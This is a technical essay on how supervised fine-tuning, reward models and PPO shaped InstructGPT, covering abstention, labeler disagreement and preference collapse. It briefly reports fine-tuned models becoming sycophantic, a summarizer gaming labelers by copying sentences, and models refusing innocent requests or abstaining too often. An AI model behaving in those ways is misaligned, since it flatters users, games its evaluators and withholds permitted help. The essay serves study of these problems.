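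SFT made the model more truthful, so these results don't support a simple claim that supervised training teaches models to lie. But nearly all of the gain came from answers that avoided falsehood by giving no useful information. When the prompt also instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the SFT model was truthful 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 percent for InstructGPT. Only 20.6 percent of the SFT model's answers were both truthful and informative.

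This resembles the withholding that Schulman warned about, but the test doesn't show the cause. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure which facts the base model knew, and a model may repeat a popular myth even when its training text also contained the truth. InstructGPT's advantage also depended on size. At 1.3 billion parameters, its answers were both truthful and informative 28.5 percent of the time, barely more than the SFT model's 26.7 percent.

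### Training a model to abstain

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". They used the set in which half the facts were unknown. At its best point in training, the relabeled model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Multiplying these figures gives its results over the whole test:

| Labels for unknown facts | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
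|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The relabeled model made fewer than half as many errors, but its rate of correct answers was also about seven points lower. It degraded less under long training. After 50 epochs, it still got 61.8 percent of its attempted answers right, although it attempted slightly fewer.

On most tests, however, the relabeled model would look worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the relabeled model scores 36.3 and the model that always guesses scores 43.0. A developer who chooses between model versions by accuracy will therefore pick the guesser, even if SFT is the only training. This scoring rule also favors guessing in reinforcement learning, since a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher average reward than abstaining.

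Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with PPO. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$
2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3
$$

If abstaining loses 3 points, guessing is better at any *p* above zero. If abstaining loses nothing, guessing is better only when *p* is above 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first rule guessed more, and the one trained with the second abstained more. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. Setting those scores is difficult when they come from a reward model. Schulman said that the reward model OpenAI trained on rankings was a poor guide to how much better one answer was than another.

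Relabeling has practical limits. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions. The labels also apply only to the model they tested, and using them to train a more knowledgeable model would teach it to withhold facts it knows. A developer with less computing power could stop training early, which avoided most of the damage in their experiment and requires no sorting. Dropping the unknown facts also avoided most of the damage, but it requires identifying those facts first and removes the examples that could teach the model to admit ignorance.

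Long answers are harder still, because a biography may contain eight facts that the model knows and two that it doesn't. Replacing the biography with "I don't know" would lose the eight, so someone has to rewrite it without the other two. Kang and colleagues avoided this rewriting by using reinforcement learning, with a reward model to estimate a score of 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They found that reward models also guess when they score unfamiliar claims. One was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Its training data gave high scores to facts it could not verify, and it scored unfamiliar claims too high. Another, trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not overrate them.

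| Training of Llama 2 7B | True facts in biographies (%) | True facts in film and book plots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47 | 45 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64 | 80 |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an unfamiliar title, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and his owner, Jimmy. The model from the last row wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the SFT model and used an automatic fact-checker's verdicts, so their gains reflect extra information as well as a different training method.

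Reinforcement learning may also need demonstrations to get started. Goldberg notes that it can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it. He suggests teaching the response with SFT first, then using reinforcement learning to adjust when the model uses it. Either method can still make a model abstain too often.

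## Preferences that one written answer cannot express

A demonstration leaves a lot out, even when labelers write carefully, cover varied requests and state only facts the model has already learned. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and another says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

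A demonstration of the short answer doesn't record how much worse the long one would have been, or which feature of the short answer mattered. The labeler may have wanted to be brief or to avoid recommending one metal, and a model that generalizes from the wrong feature will be too brief or too noncommittal elsewhere. A single answer also can't show where the acceptable range ends, such as whether ten words would have been enough, or whether the labeler would have written something else for a jeweler's website or for a user who had no idea where to start.

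More demonstrations recover some of this information. If many labelers answer the question and none writes more than 100 words, the model learns to stay within that length. But how often people write a kind of answer is a poor guide to its quality. Labelers may avoid long answers because readers dislike them, or because long answers take more time to write.

Evaluating model outputs let OpenAI's labelers record much more than one written answer can express. They graded each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it met the constraints in the request or gave harmful advice.

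### Weighing helpfulness against harm

The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation show how much judgment can go into one answer. For most tasks, OpenAI told labelers to value truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But they were to prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was meant for a high-stakes use such as therapy or legal advice.

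To apply this rule, a labeler has to estimate two differences and know the setting. Suppose a user wants help with a letter to a landlord. A labeler might write a firm, specific letter for a general writing tool and a more guarded one for a service that gives legal advice. Both could be excellent answers to the same prompt, but training on either one alone would not teach the model when to write the other.

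InstructGPT's labelers usually couldn't see how an output would be used. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them to judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what people would do with it. Toxic text does harm in a chatbot, for example, but can help a developer train a program to detect toxicity. Labelers also had to infer what users intended. OpenAI's customers and the people using those customers' products could want different things, since a company may want to keep people on its platform longer than they would like.

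These priorities applied only to the final evaluation, since helpfulness came first in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse requests involves difficult design decisions. Applications differ in how much risk they can accept, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. Because OpenAI tested both the SFT model and InstructGPT against priorities that their training data did not follow, their scores for truthfulness and harmlessness may understate what either training method could achieve.

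### Disagreement between careful people

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Held-out labelers, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3 percent, so poor screening is unlikely to explain the lower rate among the training labelers.

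Labelers' mistakes and real differences in what they want can produce the same agreement rate. A rate of about 73 percent would result if every comparison had a right answer and each labeler independently chose it 84 percent of the time. It would also result if labelers never made mistakes, but all agreed on 45 percent of comparisons and split evenly on the other 55 percent. Better labelers or majority votes would help with mistakes, but a majority vote hides real disagreement. Collecting several judgments of each pair would help distinguish these cases, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

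*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for variation caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and similar faults, and "signal" for disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experiences. The two can be hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

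Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. People favored opposite answers on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where every preference was slight or absent. The researchers then looked for causes in small samples of these disagreements. The table gives the most common causes found in both datasets, and one disagreement can have several.

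| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |

The researchers agreed only moderately about what caused the disagreements, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but matters of taste and unclear requests far outnumbered errors. Developers still often treat such disagreements as bad data. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, which made the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

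### Sixty users who want brevity and forty who want detail

Suppose 100 users send the same prompt, with no indication of how much detail they want. Sixty want a brief answer and forty want a detailed one. If labelers have the same preferences in the same proportions, 60 percent of the demonstrations are brief and 40 percent are detailed. The best-fitting SFT model reproduces these proportions, as it would with a mixture of careful and careless answers, but here there are no bad answers to remove.

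Suppose 60 of 100 users want brief answers and 40 want detailed ones. A model gives brief answers 60% of the time and detailed answers 40% of the time, but has no way to match them to users. On average, 36 of the users who want brevity get it and 16 of those who want detail get it, so 52 users are satisfied.

Suppose instead that labelers compare the two answers, and the brief one wins 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives the brief answer a slightly higher score. A model that always writes the highest-scoring answer then gives everyone the brief one.

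| Model | Satisfied users who want brevity | Satisfied users who want detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, sampling from its probabilities | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Trained to maximize a single reward | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Knows what each user wants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An SFT model would also give everyone a brief answer if the program always chose the model's more probable answer. Neither training method serves the forty users reliably, because the model lacks information about the user.

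InstructGPT's reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's answer probabilities away from those of the SFT model. This limits the change, but less than one might expect. In the standard model of comparisons, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty has strength β, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has these odds of writing a brief answer:

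$$
\frac{p(\text{brief})}{p(\text{detailed})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\; e^{\,0.41/\beta}
$$

OpenAI set β to 0.02, which gives odds of about a billion to one against a detailed answer. Training may stop well before the model reaches those odds, but it pushes the model toward them. Even at β = 1, the share of detailed answers falls from 40 to 31 percent.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. In the example, this would restore the 60/40 mixture but lower the number of satisfied users from 60 to 52. Matching support is a better goal when a model should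 reflect the range of opinion, as when a restaurant chain wants to know which of two dishes its customers would prefer.

A compromise might satisfy more users than either a short answer or a detailed one. The model could begin with a short answer and add details below, although some users who prefer short answers would still find that too long. But many disagreements, such as whether to comply with a request or refuse it, leave little room for compromise.

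### How a reward model combines different people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model can't see. In the example, it is the length each user wants. They prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. If *A* is the set of answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *a* to *b*, the Borda count is

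$$
\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)
$$

where an answer compared with itself counts as one half. With only two answers, the majority's choice wins. With more, it can lose. Suppose labelers also see a rambling answer. The sixty users who want brevity like it least, while the other forty prefer it to the brief answer but not to the detailed one.

| Answer | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Borda count |
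|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Rambling | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The detailed answer now scores highest, even though 60 percent of users still prefer the brief one to it. Its score rises because everyone prefers it to the rambling answer. The group a reward model favors can therefore depend on which other answers labelers happen to compare.

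A comparison also does not show how strongly someone prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grants and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning the grants gives an average gain of 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving them out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

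Demonstrations don't solve this problem either. If labelers wrote what each user wanted, a fifth of the answers would mention the grants. The SFT model would then mention them a fifth of the time, to rich and poor students alike.

Conflicting labeling criteria can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both for 25.1 percent.

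They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4 percent in the best case, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A range can show that people or criteria disagree about an answer, which helps a developer avoid divisive ones, but it doesn't show which answer the current user would prefer.

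### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers also shaped the data by writing the labeling instructions and answering questions about difficult cases. Customers influenced it through their prompts. Most of these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which favored the company's own networks.

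Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the unseen group's preferences, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they were trained on. This is good evidence that the preferences extend to similar workers on the same project, but only weak evidence that they extend to other people.

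OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the average labeler's preference might be the wrong target. It suggested giving a minority group's preferences more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. It also planned to study how to condition models on the values of specific populations.

### Training with information about the user

SFT can condition a model on its user without changing the loss. Without information about the user, the best-fitting model averages over everyone who might have sent the prompt, just as it averages over facts that only the labeler knows. If each training prompt includes a reliable description of the user, the model can learn to answer that user. In the 60/40 example, a note that the user likes detail would be enough. But an unreliable note can do harm. If the note is right for only 55 percent of the users in each group, a model that follows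 it satisfies 55 of the 100 users, while a model that is always brief satisfies 60.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. All the models were versions of an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, except for some of the prompted ones. The fine-tuned versions used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the personalized version, the researchers also trained ten vectors for each participant and placed them before the prompt. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response.

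| Model | Chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual preferences | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5 |
| Original model | 22.0 |
| Prompted with a description of the participant | 17.7 |

Adding individual preferences to pooled training helped little, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. One reason may be that people who want different things often ask different questions, so the pooled model can adapt to the request. In the 60/40 example, every user has the same prompt, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. Prompting did poorly mostly because its answers were shorter, and participants tended to choose longer ones. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both, but these traits may not be good for users in the long run.

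This experiment used comparisons, so it doesn't show what SFT alone would achieve. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares supervised and preference methods more directly on personalized writing tasks, such as headlines and abstracts. Two supervised methods beat ordinary DPO on most tasks because good preference pairs for individual users were hard to obtain. But the paper's best preference method beat the supervised ones by 5.1 to 18.2 percent on word overlap with reference texts. Supervised data can be the better choice when comparisons are poor, although word overlap is only a rough measure of what a user would like.

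Someone still has to supply answers suited to each user. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives a stronger model a user's profile, has it predict that user's answer, and trains on the most probable prediction. If the stronger model estimates a 60 percent chance that a user wants brevity, the resulting demonstration is brief and does not show the uncertainty. The predictions may also be wrong. In a related test, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play their participants. Given a participant's profile and conversations, it identified that person's favorite of the four models 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

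Training a model to match a group's opinions has a similar weakness. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes adapting four models to 13 demographic groups by prompting, SFT and DPO. The training data came from each group's most common answers to Pew Research Center surveys, so it left out minority views within the groups. The adapted models matched some groups' opinions much better than others', even with equal training budgets.

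More information about a user doesn't always help. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, got better results by selecting the values relevant to each question than by including a user's whole profile in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that reward models given a user's past comparisons failed to infer the user's preferences from them. A more basic difficulty, according to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), is that most users provide very little feedback.

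### Asking the user

When the model has no information about the user, it can respond with a clarifying question. This adds an exchange, but it could let the model satisfy all 100 users in the example. SFT can teach this behavior through demonstrations that contain a question when important information is missing and a direct answer when it isn't.

InstructGPT's training did little to teach the model to ask clarifying questions. Labelers skipped very unclear prompts, which removed many of the best opportunities to demonstrate such questions. During reinforcement learning, each episode ended after one response, so the reward model scored a question before any user could reply.

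Automatic evaluation can also discourage clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to unclear requests, it gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to those that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that answered several interpretations. They also found six comparisons on unclear requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, where one model had asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of the six. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a developer who chooses between models by such grades risks discarding the ones that ask for clarification.

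## How InstructGPT added comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and InstructGPT's second and third stages rely on this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an earlier version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They wanted to teach behavior that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, while reinforcement learning trained the robot to do what the reward model scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behavior such as the backflip.

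*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, with labelers choosing the best of four outputs. Training the model to continue stories in a positive tone took only 5,000 choices. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Some labelers may also have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

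The researchers failed to catch this in time, partly because they collected comparisons continuously during training. They recommended working in batches instead, as InstructGPT does: collect comparisons, train a reward model, train the language model, then repeat.

### Prompts for each stage

Labelers wrote the first prompts themselves, basing some on customers' applications for access. A separate labeler first reduced the applications to vague task descriptions to keep the applicants anonymous. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for these prompts and released this SFT-only model as a beta in January 2021.

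Customers began sending instructions once they had a model that accepted them. OpenAI collected the prompts they typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models by hand. It left out requests from finished products because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground, where a notice appeared whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model. The table shows how many training prompts came from each source.

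| Stage | Labelers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share | What labelers added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | One written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

Taking more prompts from customers made the typical prompt shorter. The median prompt has 283 tokens in the SFT set, where many of the labelers' prompts include worked examples, and 64 in the reward-model set. The PPO set averages six prompts per customer, so about 5,000 customers contributed to it.

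The later stages are therefore less limited by a narrow range of prompts than SFT was. Adding prompts for PPO also takes much less work, because nobody has to write or judge answers to them.

### Ranking several answers at once

In the second stage, a labeler received a prompt with four to nine answers, graded each answer separately, then ranked them all on one page. Answers of similar quality could share a rank. Most answers came from SFT models, and some from models that OpenAI had already trained with PPO.

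A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts in the training set therefore gave between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate judgments, because if answer A ranks above B, and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 19 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. Ranking still saves time, because the labeler has to read and understand the prompt only once.

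Unlike demonstrations, rankings include examples of what to avoid. The SFT model from the earlier example learned from 70 careful and 30 careless answers, and is now careful 70 percent of the time. If it writes four answers to a prompt, the chance that they include both kinds is 75 percent. With nine answers, the chance is 96 percent. A labeler who prefers careful answers will rank them higher however many careless ones there are. The low ranking counts against careless answers, which the model would have learned to imitate if they had been demonstrations.

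A labeler who would have written a careless answer may still recognize a better one. But someone who doesn't check dates when writing will probably also miss wrong dates when ranking.

### Turning rankings into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, far more scores than labelers could supply. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model to predict the labelers' rankings, so that it could score answers no labeler had seen. The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose final layer outputs a single score for a prompt and answer, instead of a probability for each token.

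Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to answer *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

$$
-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}
$$

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

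| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Predicted chance of this preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

If the reward model scores a careful answer 1 point above a careless one, it predicts that labelers will prefer the careful answer 73 percent of the time. The loss is 0.31 when a labeler prefers the careful answer and 1.31 when a labeler prefers the careless one. If labelers choose the careful answer in 73 of 100 such comparisons, a 1-point gap gives the lowest average loss. If they choose it in 90, the best gap is about 2.2 points. The gap therefore reflects how consistently labelers prefer one answer to the other.

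The reward model can also separate important errors from harmless variation, whereas the SFT loss weights both equally. A labeler can rank an answer lower because it gives a wrong date. If two answers differ only in "large" and "big", the labeler can mark them as tied. OpenAI dropped ties from the training data, so such a pair has no effect on the reward model's scores.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Labelers compared only answers to the same prompt, so the rankings also don't determine how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does not affect the ideal result of the next stage, because two reward functions that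 differ only by an amount set by the prompt have the same best model.

OpenAI first shuffled the answer pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted. When a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same answer eight times in a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, which also reduced computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

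A second pass through the data still made the reward model clearly worse at predicting new comparisons, so OpenAI stopped after one. OpenAI had continued SFT despite a rising validation loss, but the reward model only has to predict comparisons, and its validation loss measures how well it does that.

The same reward model scored the outputs of language models of all three sizes, including one with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues found that larger reward models could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

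### What PPO maximizes

In the third stage, the language model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model's weights. The adjustments aim to maximize

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln p_\theta(z)\right]
$$

where *x* is a customer's prompt, *y* is an answer sampled from the model in training, and *z* is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

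The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores the whole answer. Training can't follow the slope of this score directly, as it does with the SFT loss, because an answer consists of separate tokens and doesn't change smoothly with the weights. PPO instead samples answers, then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. Another network with 6 billion parameters, the value function, estimates the expected result. It starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO also limits each round of updates, so that moving a token's probability more than 20 percent in the favored direction brings no further benefit.

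The sampled answers are on-policy data, meaning the model being trained generated them. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the model to continue from its own words, which SFT never does. If the model tends to make a mistake that no labeler would make, the mistake will appear in its samples, and a low score will make it less likely.

**The KL penalty** is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the SFT model. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If an answer has become 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.09, which is small compared with a reward gap of 1. But the penalty adds up over tokens, so doubling the probability of every token in a 100-token answer gives a penalty of about 1.4.

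The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is a reverse KL divergence, so it mainly penalizes the model for writing things that the SFT model almost never would, rather than for dropping things that the SFT model does write. In the 70/30 example, giving up careless answers entirely produces a divergence of only 0.36, which adds a penalty of 0.007.

OpenAI includes the penalty because the reward model can be wrong, especially about answers unlike those that labelers ranked. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a model trained on a sentiment score without such a constraint would write incoherent text. For InstructGPT, people gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to those trained with the penalty's weight, β, set to 2. The best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

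**The pretraining term** adds ordinary next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 first learned from. OpenAI added it because training on customers' prompts alone made the models worse at some public tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with this term PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

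They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace this term. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, setting γ to 20 or more reversed the declines in scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not, even though the penalty in this experiment kept the model close to GPT-3 itself. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so the model can still change on other kinds of text.

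The model wrote 256,000 answers during PPO, about eight for each prompt. For the largest model, PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, twelve times as much as SFT but less than 2 percent of what GPT-3's pretraining took. The versions that OpenAI made the default for its customers in January 2022 were trained with the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method.

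### Two different SFT models

PPO starts from a different SFT model than the baseline in the paper's results. The baseline was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while the starting model was trained on them for 2, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. The starting model is also the reference for the KL penalty. The comparison between InstructGPT and the baseline is therefore between two complete training recipes, rather than one model before and after PPO.

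Ouyang and colleagues tried starting PPO from models trained for one or two epochs, with 0, 10 or 50 percent pretraining text. Only the 10 percent mix stood out, and the final results did not seem sensitive to the exact choice. They did not include a 16-epoch starting model in these tests. Stopping at two epochs may have left PPO with more varied answers to select from, since long training on one answer per prompt tends to make a model's answers less varied, but this is a guess.

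### The 70/30 mixture after reinforcement learning

In this example, PPO starts from the SFT model that is careful 70 percent of the time, and the reward model gives careful answers 1 point and careless answers 0. To keep the numbers simple, β is 0.5 and the pretraining term is left out. The table shows the average reward and the penalty for moving away from the SFT model at different rates of careful answers.

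| How often the model is careful | Average reward | KL divergence from the SFT model | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| 94.5% | 0.945 | 0.191 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.309 | 0.835 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.357 | 0.822 |

The best rate is 94.5 percent. With the SFT loss, a model that was careful 99 percent of the time did worse than one that was careful half the time. Here, the model that is careful 99 percent of the time does much better than the SFT model it started from.

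The odds of a brief answer calculated earlier come from a general formula for the best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from previous work:

$$
p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, careful answers get 0.7 × *e*² = 5.17 and careless answers get 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The share of careful answers is 5.17/5.47, or 94.5 percent.

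The share of careless demonstrations still affects the starting point, but the reward can outweigh it, even though a gap of 1 means that labelers prefer the careful answer only 73 percent of the time. The ideal model is careful 86.4 percent of the time with β = 1 and 99.7 percent of the time with β = 0.2. With OpenAI's value of 0.02, it would give a careless answer about once in 10²² attempts. At that setting, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 150, even when the reward model has scored the worse answer higher.

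### Why real training only approximates the ideal

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because *Z*(*x*) would require the score of every possible answer. PPO learns only from the answers the model writes. Suppose one answer scores 1 point above all the others, but the SFT model would write it only once in a million attempts. With β = 0.02, the formula gives that answer nearly all the probability. But InstructGPT wrote only about eight answers to each prompt in training, so it would almost certainly never write this one, and PPO could not reinforce it. Learning from similar prompts might gradually make the answer more likely, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

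Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the ideal result. They used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and an automatic sentiment score as the reward, so they could estimate the ideal by sampling many continuations and reweighting them with the formula. After training on 2 million continuations, the model's reward was still well below the ideal, though longer training closed most of the gap. InstructGPT trained on about an eighth as many answers. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but there is little reason to assume that InstructGPT came close to the ideal.

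The model also uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that improves the answer to one prompt can change the answers to others, so the model may be unable to reach the ideal probabilities for all of them. The value function's expectations are only estimates, and the pretraining term trains the weights for a different goal. Not reaching the exact solution may be useful when β is 0.02, because that solution would greatly amplify small errors in the reward model.

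Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the SFT model's, plus a term containing *Z*(*x*). This term cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The language model can then be trained with that loss directly on the labelers' comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training simpler to implement and more stable.

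## What comparison training improved and what it left unsolved

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4 percent of the time over those of the model trained on demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues measured this with the 175-billion-parameter versions of both models, on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The lead is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of it, because InstructGPT was also trained with more human judgments, more prompts and more computation.

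### How much each stage gained

The table shows how often labelers preferred either InstructGPT or the SFT model to other models of the same size. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points.

| Other model | InstructGPT preferred (%) | SFT model preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 79 | 73.2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | 78 | 70.2 |
| SFT model | 73.4 | – |
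| GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt | 71 | – |

GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT more often than the T0 and FLAN models did, so it probably also lost to the SFT model more often than they did, perhaps three times in four. If so, SFT improved on GPT-3 about as much as the two later stages improved on the SFT model. This estimate is rough because the win rates for some pairs of models don't always predict the win rates for others.

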